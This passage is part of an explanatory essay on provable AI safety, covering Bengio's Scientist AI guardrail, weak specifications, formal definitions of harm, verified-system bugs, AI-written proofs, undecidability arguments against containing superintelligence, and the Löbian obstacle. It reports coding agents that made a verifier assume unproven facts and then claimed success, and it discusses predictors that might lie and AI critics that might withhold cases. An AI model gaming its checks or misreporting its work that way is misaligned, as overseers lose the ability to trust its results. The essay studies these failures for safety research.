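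The proof uses a supermartingale, as the certificates for infinite models do. Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Observations come from the true theory, so *W* is never expected to rise, and the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior of the true theory stays above δ times its prior, and therefore above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory passes the test.

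Here is an example with three theories that had equal priors:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 8% | 0.05% |
| C | 2% | 5% |

With δ at 10 percent, α can be 0.03. The rule keeps A and B and drops C, so the bound is 0.05 percent. But this bound may fail with probability 10 percent, and that is far too high for a claim about extinction. With δ at 0.1 percent, α has to be below 0.00033. The rule then keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 5 percent. At the same δ, with a million equally likely theories instead of three, a theory holding less than a billionth of the posterior could block an action.

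A simpler theorem applies when the data are independent samples from one fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm gives a valid upper bound. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent's actions usually change the data it sees.

Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Suppose the true probability that an incident escalates is 0.02, but every theory on the list gives a probability of 0.01 or less. More data will make the system more confident in 0.01, and its bound will be half the true risk. Hatfield-Dodds's point about undiscovered mechanisms is a reason to expect such gaps. Bengio and colleagues mention that using theories of only part of the world might avoid the need for a complete and correct theory, but they leave this as an open problem.

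One experiment tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, and a hidden rule determines which features are valuable. A lever pays roughly the number of valuable features it has, plus random noise, but the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The agent seeks high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible hidden rules, each of which is a theory, and a game lasts up to 25 turns. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit.

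Over 10,000 games for each setting, the results depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it blocked few levers, and explosions were frequent.
- In between, it did about as well as simply averaging the risk over all the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

Since each hidden rule has a prior of 1 in 1,024, the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.001, which is probably in or near the range where the guardrail blocks almost everything. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 percent chance of exploding. Even a guardrail given the hidden rule let many agents die when the limit was 10 percent per turn, because a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 percent chance of dying overall.

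The method does offer a way to prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts *recorded* harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the sensors work, so data can never eliminate either, and the guardrail keeps both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as a harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

Bengio's non-profit LawZero is now trying to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the Canadian and German governments are contributing 300 million Canadian dollars. A neural network would learn to approximate the posterior, since nobody could calculate it exactly. The new danger is that a network that judges whether actions are harmful might itself acquire goals and lie.

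*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses that danger. The training data separate facts, such as measurements, from claims, which are written as "this person said that". Training rewards the network for matching the posterior and never for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that the network estimates would raise the probability of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

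The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if one in a billion is dangerous and training raises this at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because sustained deception takes many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards those errors, but they say neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra from the assumption that the second number exists, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on the informal argument that the product is small.

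The 2026 paper still requires a correct model of the world to be among the hypotheses. It supports this assumption by letting hypotheses be computer programs of any length, a much broader class than the 1,024 rules of the gambling machine. It defines a dangerous predictor as one that raises the risk of harm *according to the posterior*. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the real hazards. If the data contain no evidence of some way to cause a catastrophe, a perfectly honest predictor could approve it. *AI and World Models* (2026) similarly argues that any proof of safety depends on a world model, both for Scientist AI and for a proposed "Engineer AI" that would write proofs for others to check.

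## How can anyone tell that the specification is right?

Even with a perfect world model, an agent that provably meets its specification could do something terrible that the specification allows. No proof can rule this out, because a proof relates one mathematical statement to another, and nobody has written down what people want as a mathematical statement. Someone could write a second, more general specification and prove that the first implies it, but there would still be no proof that the second is right. At some point a person has to read a formula and judge whether it matches what they meant.

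### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

The obvious fixes still allow wrong outputs. If the output must be as long as the input, the program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program can return [1, 1, 3]. Requiring each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input solves the problem. Together with the rule about order, this allows only one output for each input.

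*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. To prove that a specification is strong, the paper's tool calls the program twice on the same input and uses the verifier to try to prove that the outputs are equal. The verifier uses only the specification, not the program's code, so it can succeed only if the specification allows a single output. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool looks for an altered program that still passes verification but gives a different output.

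One of the programs they examined calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that someone can climb it. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber who can reach one unit, the program returns 462. An altered version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 verified programs in the language Dafny, and 85 percent were weak. A weak specification isn't always a mistake. The payment program's limit of 100 dollars is meant to allow many behaviours, and a safety specification for an agent should exclude catastrophes and leave almost everything else open. A strong specification can also be wrong, for example if it requires the list to be in descending order when the programmer wanted ascending. The test of a safety specification is whether it allows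 any bad behaviour, and applying that test requires a definition of "bad".

### What counts as killing all humans?

In the extinction formula, the event *K* is the set of histories in which "the agent has killed every human". That phrase still needs a definition, and each part of it is hard to define.

A broad definition of "human" makes this specification less safe. *K* happens only when no humans are left, so the more things count as human, the harder *K* is to reach. If frozen embryos count, an agent could kill everyone else and avoid *K* by leaving one freezer running. A rule against killing *all* humans therefore needs a narrow definition, although a rule against killing *any* human would need a broad one. The definition of death raises a similar problem. If death requires the brain to stop working, an agent could put everyone into a permanent coma without killing them.

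The specification must also deal with the difference between killing and allowing to die. If *K* includes allowing people to die, an agent that manages a warehouse might violate the specification by failing to stop an asteroid. It could be sure of meeting the specification only by acquiring enough power to prevent every catastrophe, which would be unsafe. But if *K* excludes all omissions, an agent that runs the world's water supply could stop pumping without violating the specification. The law handles this through duties, so a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is more to blame than a passer-by. A formal version would have to list the agent's duties in advance. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out a similar ambiguity in Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm", which might mean causing harm by doing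 nothing or merely failing to help.

"Caused by the agent" is no easier to define. Under the simplest test, the agent caused the deaths if they would not have happened without its action. This test is too broad, because an agent that books a train ticket would count as causing an extinction if the traveller happened to sit beside a future terrorist and gave them the idea. It is also too narrow. If two agents release equally deadly viruses on the same day, either agent's absence would not have saved anyone, so neither counts as a cause. The definition could end the agent's responsibility wherever a person makes a free decision, but then an agent could persuade someone to release a virus without counting as a cause.

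### Two formal definitions of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Computer scientists have since tried to define harm with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with equations for calculating some from others, so one can set a variable to a different value and work out what would have happened.

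Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, the expected harm is the average of

`max(0, U(default) − U(actual))`

over everything that might happen. The maximum stops benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

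They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, so survival figures alone can't distinguish them. But the first never harms anyone, while half of the people the second kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 10 percent. A specification that mentions harm therefore needs a world model that represents why people die, as well as how often.

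*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm, which closely follows the one in that paper, requires that the outcome be worse than the default and that the action caused it in place of a better one. Beckers and colleagues define "caused" more broadly than the simple test does. An action counts as a cause if the alternative action would have led to the better outcome while *some* of the other facts stayed as they actually were.

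One of their examples shows the difference. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. If it hadn't, a nearby rebel group would have killed all the refugees. Their utility is 1 if they live and 0 if they die.

- On Richens and colleagues' basic formula, with "don't bomb" as the default action, the refugees die either way. The harm is max(0, 0 − 0), which is 0.
- On Beckers and colleagues' definition, we may hold fixed the fact that the rebels actually killed nobody. Without the bomb, and with that fact unchanged, the refugees live. So the bombing caused their deaths, the outcome is below a default of 1, and the drone harmed them.

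The second verdict is surely right, and this matters for extinction, because the basic formula would clear an agent that killed everyone the day before a rival agent would have. Richens and colleagues also have a more general formula, which follows the action's effects only along chosen causal paths and gives the right answer here. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths, so the modeller can pick whichever ones give the desired answer.

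Another objection to default actions is that the formula can miss harm they cause. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing the standard medicine is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor did what the default required.

Their definition also gives the modeller a lot of freedom. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a fence instead, which injures its passenger, Bob. If the model contains only the options of hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis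 is meant to locate such disagreements rather than settle them. That could help a court, but a verifier needs the answer before the agent acts, and the developer, who wants the agent to pass, may write the list of options.

Even with the options settled, deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect that this won't matter in practice because the models will have few variables. That seems reasonable for a model of a car crash, but much less so for a world model detailed enough to include every route to extinction.

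### Writing a stricter specification instead

Even if someone solved all these problems and defined *K* perfectly, an agent that never caused *K* could still imprison everyone, seize control of every government, or kill all but a thousand people. Adding a clause against each of these would help, but only against disasters that somebody had thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

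| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The judgement of a group of people |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts audited by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety in general |
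| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation |

The payment limit is at level 3. Level 7 is probably out of reach, but a specification doesn't have to describe everything people want. It can use a *conservative* condition *Q*, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If every history that satisfies *Q* is free of catastrophe, proving *Q* is enough. People don't have to settle the borderline cases of *K* as long as they agree that *Q* excludes them. For example, people who disagree about whether an omission can be a killing may still agree that an agent that can only operate a brewery's valves won't exterminate humanity.

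Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that a condition of this kind exists even for very powerful agents. More precisely, he hypothesises that there is a list of humanly understandable features of possible futures such that keeping every feature close to zero is feasible and makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. The condition would demand more than "don't kill everyone" but less than everything humanity might endorse. Dalrymple hopes to base it on a mathematical account of the boundaries that separate people and groups from their surroundings. He compares it to the law, which has reduced bad behaviour by clearly prohibiting things that are definitely bad.

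The comparison with the law also shows why the specification is hard to write. A surgeon may cross the boundary of a patient's body because the patient consents, but an agent might obtain consent by deception. Courts can decide what counts as consent as cases arise, whereas a formal specification has to define it from the start. Some conservative conditions avoid such concepts, such as requiring that the agent have no incentive to influence the outside world. That would rule out most catastrophes, but also most of the tasks people want agents to do.

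At level 4, a neural network learns a concept like "harm" from human judgements, and the formula treats its output as a fact about the state of the world. The formula could then require the probability of ever reaching a state the network rates as harmful to be below 0.001. A proof of this could be sound, but it would apply only to the concept of harm the network learned. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the data may not determine that concept. When a system infers people's goals from their behaviour, many different goals usually fit equally well, however much data there is.

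A developer can also use several specifications at once and accept only agents that meet all of them. This helps if the specifications have different gaps. But if three groups of experts all forget the same disaster, an agent could meet all three specifications and still cause it. Specifications can also conflict, as when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a *rulebook*, which ranks the rules to determine which one the car should break.

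### How optimisation exploits a proxy

A specification that stands in for what people want is a proxy. It can be accurate in nearly every ordinary case and still fail once an agent searches for the best way to satisfy it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose an agent compares a million plans and picks the most profitable one that a harm detector allows. A hundred of the plans are harmful, and these are the most profitable because they ignore the harm to other people. The detector catches 99 of them. An agent that chose a plan at random would have a one in a million chance of picking the harmful plan that the detector missed. But this agent picks it every time, because it is the most profitable plan that the detector allows.

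Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, which removes some of the pressure to exploit the harm detector's mistakes. An agent that must make its harm score as low as possible has a reason to keep looking for states that the detector wrongly rates as extremely safe, while an agent that only has to stay under a limit can stop looking once it does. But the agent still has a task to do, and if harmful plans do the task best, it still has a reason to find ones that the detector wrongly rates as safe.

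The same thing happens with AI systems that write proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using coding agents to write and verify security software. When one agent couldn't prove parts of its code, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume the missing facts, then reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp banned it. An agent then excluded code from verification in many places instead, which Philipp could not ban outright because some code has to stay outside the proof.

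### Specification errors in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate by sending messages, and such systems are notoriously hard to get right. They found 16 bugs:

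- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For instance, Verdi's code assumed that a single read from the network would always return a complete request.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool could report that *any* program was correct if the underlying prover had crashed.
- Two were in the specifications.

They looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. So the verification worked as intended, and the mistakes were in its assumptions.

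One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank running the changed program could pay the same bill twice. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, didn't include this requirement, and the proof couldn't be used to decide whose understanding was right.

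More recent cases follow the same pattern. Philipp's agents produced code with 49,280 verified conditions, but the code still contained several errors. In one program for secure connections, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, but the program couldn't read the first encrypted message sent by a standard program. Another program packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme.

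The reference definition itself can also contain errors. Symbolic Software (2026) reported one in a formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. One formula used the fixed number 1664 where the standard requires a number that depends on the setting. At the lowest setting, the faulty formula turns a 0 into 832. Any program proved correct against this specification would have been wrong. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with a maker of cryptographic libraries at the time, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

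The proof assistant can also fail. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its proof checker that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A week earlier, Lean had fixed a similar bug, which a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second proof checker offers only partial protection, since a researcher showed that one proof could exploit separate bugs in both. Such bugs matter more as capable AI systems write the proofs, because an AI under pressure to succeed might find them.

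kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to the results that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. They did expose two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the software that runs Lean programs. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification against that.

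### Ways to check a specification

Although no proof can show that a specification is right, several methods can show that one is wrong. A *vacuity test* checks whether a specification's assumptions contradict each other. If they do, every program meets the specification, because it never applies. Silva and colleagues test for this by having the verifier try to prove a false statement from the assumptions. If it succeeds, they reject the specification. If it fails, the assumptions may still contradict each other in a way the verifier couldn't detect. This test might not have caught the empty theorem about xv6 and power cuts, because a machine with a fresh disk is possible, even though it wasn't the machine anyone cared about.

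Another method is to break a program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly disables parts of a program, and it rediscovered the missing rule about duplicate requests. This took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on which part of the program the tool altered. Silva and colleagues' more elaborate version automatically found proof of weakness for 92 percent of the weak specifications in their collection.

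One can also check a specification by deriving consequences from it and seeing whether they make sense. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value. That absurd result is much easier to notice than the rule missing from the specification.

Examples with known answers work similarly. The official test cases for larger versions of the encryption scheme exposed the two-bit error in Philipp's code, although the program had passed all the tests for the smallest version. Nobody noticed the swapped key fields until the program tried to communicate with OpenSSH, which other people had written. Independent work like this helps because an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Two groups could each write a specification from the same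 informal description, then try to prove that the two are equivalent. If they aren't, the verifier may find a case where they differ.

Expert review is necessary but unreliable. Silva and colleagues compared their results with human labels for 218 specifications. The labels were wrong in 20 cases, and in 19 of those the specification was weaker than the reviewer thought. People seem to read the rule they expect and miss what the specification leaves out. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) also warns that an organisation whose program fails verification just before release may deliberately weaken the specification until the program passes. It recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

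Writing a specification can expose mistakes even if nobody proves anything surprising. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library but did find missing safety warnings and documentation that described functions incorrectly.

Most of these methods could help with a definition of *K*. Testers could write imaginary histories, including the permanent coma, the freezer full of embryos and the thousand survivors, and check that the formula classifies each one as people think it should. They could also put agents designed to cause extinction into the world model and check that the specification rejects them. The main weakness is that the testers have to think of the histories and the agents. For a sorting program, random changes find most of the gaps in the specification, but random changes to an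 agent are unlikely to produce a subtle plan for ending humanity.

### When AI writes the proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, and most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code. At least one of the models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. On an older set of problems requiring only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

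Those were models from 2025. A 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, uses the same benchmark and a newer one, Dalek Bench, where the model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing software project. AI has since worked on much larger projects, such as the xv6 kernel. In Philipp's project, verifying one encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while similar work took a junior developer about six weeks. Philipp estimates that supervision now takes 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand, though this rests on a single comparison.

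Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful solutions to the benchmark. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were bad translations, often from one formal language to another. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution, like the program that returns an empty list. Such a solution satisfies the specification as written, so it isn't cheating.

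Translating ordinary language into logic can be harder still. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) tested chip-design rules that AI had written from the designs' documentation. Only 71 of the 167 rules that reached formal verification were usable, and 86 were false alarms that would have rejected a design with no deliberately inserted bug. The AI didn't invent most of these false alarms, and 31 of them came from a single real contradiction between the documentation and the design. Better translation can't fix such cases, because the informal requirements don't describe the system that people built.

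Some tasks largely avoid this problem because one specification covers every case. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from the proof language Rocq to Lean. The company says this took two days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. People had to define only once what it means for a translation to preserve the original's meaning, and a program could then check every statement. There is no comparable definition of safe behaviour, because what is safe depends on the situation.

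As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Ammann writes that the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools to help people write and audit them. These tools would draw out requirements that people find hard to put into words and point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Supporters of the approach don't expect it to cover everything. In SoTA Letters' *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, who works on turning informal requirements into formal ones, argues for using proofs to oversee AI but says they won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

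Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two candidates differ. If one definition of *K* includes the permanent coma and another doesn't, an AI system could show people that case and ask which definition they prefer. A concrete story is easier to judge than a page of logic. But the system that searches for these cases also determines which ones people see. If it leaves one out, by mistake or on purpose, the reviewers may approve a specification that gets that case wrong. It would be safer to have several independently built systems look for such cases, and to keep the specification short enough for people to look for them too.

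## Do undecidability and self-reference rule out such proofs?

Theorems by Alan Turing, Henry Rice and Kurt Gödel rule out less than some researchers claim. These researchers argue that, because of the theorems, nobody could prove that a highly capable agent meets its specification, even if the specification is right.

### No method works for every program

A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Turing's example from 1936 is whether a given program ever stops on a given input, known as the halting problem. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If we run D on its own text, it stops if H outputs "no" and runs forever if H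 outputs "yes". Either way H is wrong, so no such H exists.

Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property.

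To see why, let the property be "never gives a harmful output", and suppose that a checker decides it. Take any harmful program U. To find out whether some program T stops on an input I, write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs T on I and throws away the result.
2. It then behaves exactly like U.

If T runs forever, Q never reaches the second step, so it outputs nothing and is safe. If T stops, Q is as harmful as U. A checker that could always decide whether Q is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Essentially the same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property.

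In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI. They define containing a superintelligence as running its program only when it will not harm people. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would then require deciding whether programs like Q are harmful, so they conclude that no algorithm can do it. The best we could hope for is a checker with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate.

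Making the checker more intelligent would not overcome undecidability. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that under known physics an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can compute anything that any other machine can. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks, but they can't solve the halting problem either.

### Choosing programs that can be proved safe

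*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the standard reply that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas designers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers can also write their programs to be easier to analyse.

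Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw this reply. They think restricted classes of programs are useless here, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. An even simpler answer is that the seL4 kernel runs arbitrary programs, and the proof about the kernel still holds.

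A system that can run any program can therefore still have provable properties. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, but the question a developer cares about may still be decidable.

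Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. Identifying them is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it at every size, but people can still settle particular sizes. When the paper appeared, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a proof checked by the proof assistant Rocq.

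Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, is complete and always gives an answer, but a verifier that guards against catastrophe can give up completeness and reject some safe programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a hostile program that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Suppose the program does harm if the verifier approves it and does nothing otherwise. A sound verifier has to reject it, and the program then does nothing. The rejection is a false alarm, but no useful program is lost.

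Fox proposes a different way around undecidability. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and a good definition of containment might also restrict *how* a machine computes. For example, a machine that wrote a secret in its memory and erased it before answering would give the same outputs as a safe machine. Fox concludes that containment in this sense may be decidable. But program Q also makes a checker for this stricter definition fail, as long as merely running T counts as harmless, so Fox's approach doesn't seem to work.

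### Agents that always stop

Melo and colleagues propose building agents only from parts that provably stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a program could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs, which makes safety decidable. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, so they add a counter that forces the loop to end.

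Safety can be undecidable even for agents that always stop. An agent could respond to a prompt of *n* characters by running some program T for *n* steps, then giving a harmful answer if T has stopped and a harmless one otherwise. This agent always stops, but it is safe for prompts of every length only if T never stops. Deciding safety for all agents of this kind would again solve the halting problem, so the designer has to limit the length of the input as well as the running time.

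These limits alone take away little capability. A cap of 10^30 steps would never interrupt a real computation, and every real computer has finite memory anyway. More capability is lost in making the check practical. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 possibilities as a manageable number, but a system with only 80 bits of memory, enough for ten characters of text, already has that many states. Their less demanding option is a gatekeeper that replaces any output it rejects with an approved dummy, which slows the agent down and makes some of its answers useless. They also stress that decidability doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent could kill everyone and still halt within its step limit.

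Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting the question to finite systems doesn't remove the difficulty. One fixed finite system can be checked, although this can take an astronomical amount of time in the worst case, but checking a property across *all* finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The proof turns a program into a logical formula that is true in some finite structure if and only if the program halts.

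The first point is right, and it is also why verifying networks takes so much computation. The second, like Rice's theorem, limits general methods. The induction for the payment program covers infinitely many finite systems, even though no algorithm could find such a proof in every case.

### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy's more general worry, in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), is that we can trust a proof only as much as the verifier that checked it. That verifier must itself be verified, and so on without end. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could make it declare itself correct. In practice, the chain usually ends with a person, whom nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can keep raising the probability that a proof is correct but never bring it to 100 percent.

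Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues that an AI supervisor able to judge everything a general AI does would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor.

That regress depends on each supervisor being as complicated as the system below it. With proofs, the supervisor can be much simpler, because a checker of a few hundred lines can check proofs written by an AI that nobody understands. Yampolskiy's conclusion still holds for the small checker and the hardware that runs it. It rules out certainty, but a claim that the risk is below 0.1 percent only requires the chance of an error in the trusted base to be small enough.

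### Does every safe system have a proof of its safety?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system running on a finite computer really has a safety property, there is a formal proof of it. Omohundro has since made the same claim without restricting it to finite computers.

But the theorem, from 1929, guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in *every* model of the axioms, meaning every structure in which all the axioms are true. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in *nonstandard* models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Some statements are true of the ordinary numbers but false in a nonstandard model, so they can't be proved from these axioms.

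An agent can be safe even if the axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it. For example, an agent could go through all possible proofs from those axioms, one per step, attacking if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1 and otherwise doing nothing. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, the agent never attacks. But a proof of its safety from the axioms would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

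The completeness theorem implies that there is a nonstandard model in which the agent attacks, but the attack comes at a step whose number is larger than every ordinary number, so no real agent ever reaches it. Stronger axioms can prove that this agent is safe, but another agent could search for a contradiction in those axioms.

A time limit removes this particular problem, because writing out every step up to the limit gives a proof, even if the proof is too long to store.

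Claims about the physical world can also be true but unprovable from a given set of axioms. Suppose an agent can't flood a town because a valve has rusted shut. If the axioms don't mention the rust, they are also true of a world in which the valve opens, so the town's safety doesn't follow from them.

Omohundro's practical advice is more convincing than the theorem. Complex systems are rarely safe by accident, and engineers who know why a system is safe should be able to turn their reasons into a proof. Omohundro estimates that the formal proof would be perhaps four to ten times as long as the informal argument. This is plausible for code that people wrote, but training a network doesn't give engineers the reasons they would need to formalise.

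### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Self-reference causes more trouble when the agent itself does the proving. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. It is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) showed that the agent cannot approve the successor on the grounds that it follows this rule.

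The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says:

*If S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S proves P.*

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P is true." Add the axiom "P is false" to S, and call the result S*. S* can then prove that S does not prove P. But if S doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, so S* has in effect proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that. So "P is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves P.

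Now return to the agent and its successor:

1. The agent needs to prove that any action the successor takes will be safe, without knowing in advance which actions those will be.
2. From the successor's code, it can prove "if the successor takes action *b*, then S proves that *b* is safe".
3. To conclude that *b* is safe, it also needs "if S proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if S already proves that *b* is safe.

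So the agent can trust the successor only about actions that S can prove safe anyway, and the agent would have to find those proofs in advance. That defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the agent can't. If S proved the third statement for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including releasing a pathogen. The same obstacle prevents the agent from trusting its own future reasoning.

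### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. For example, S0 could be ordinary arithmetic, S1 could be S0 plus the assumption that whatever S0 proves is true, and each later system could add the same assumption about the one before it. An agent that uses S5 can then trust a successor that uses S4. But after five generations the successor uses S0 and can't approve another agent that uses S0. Each generation also has weaker mathematics than its parent, although the aim was for successors to improve.

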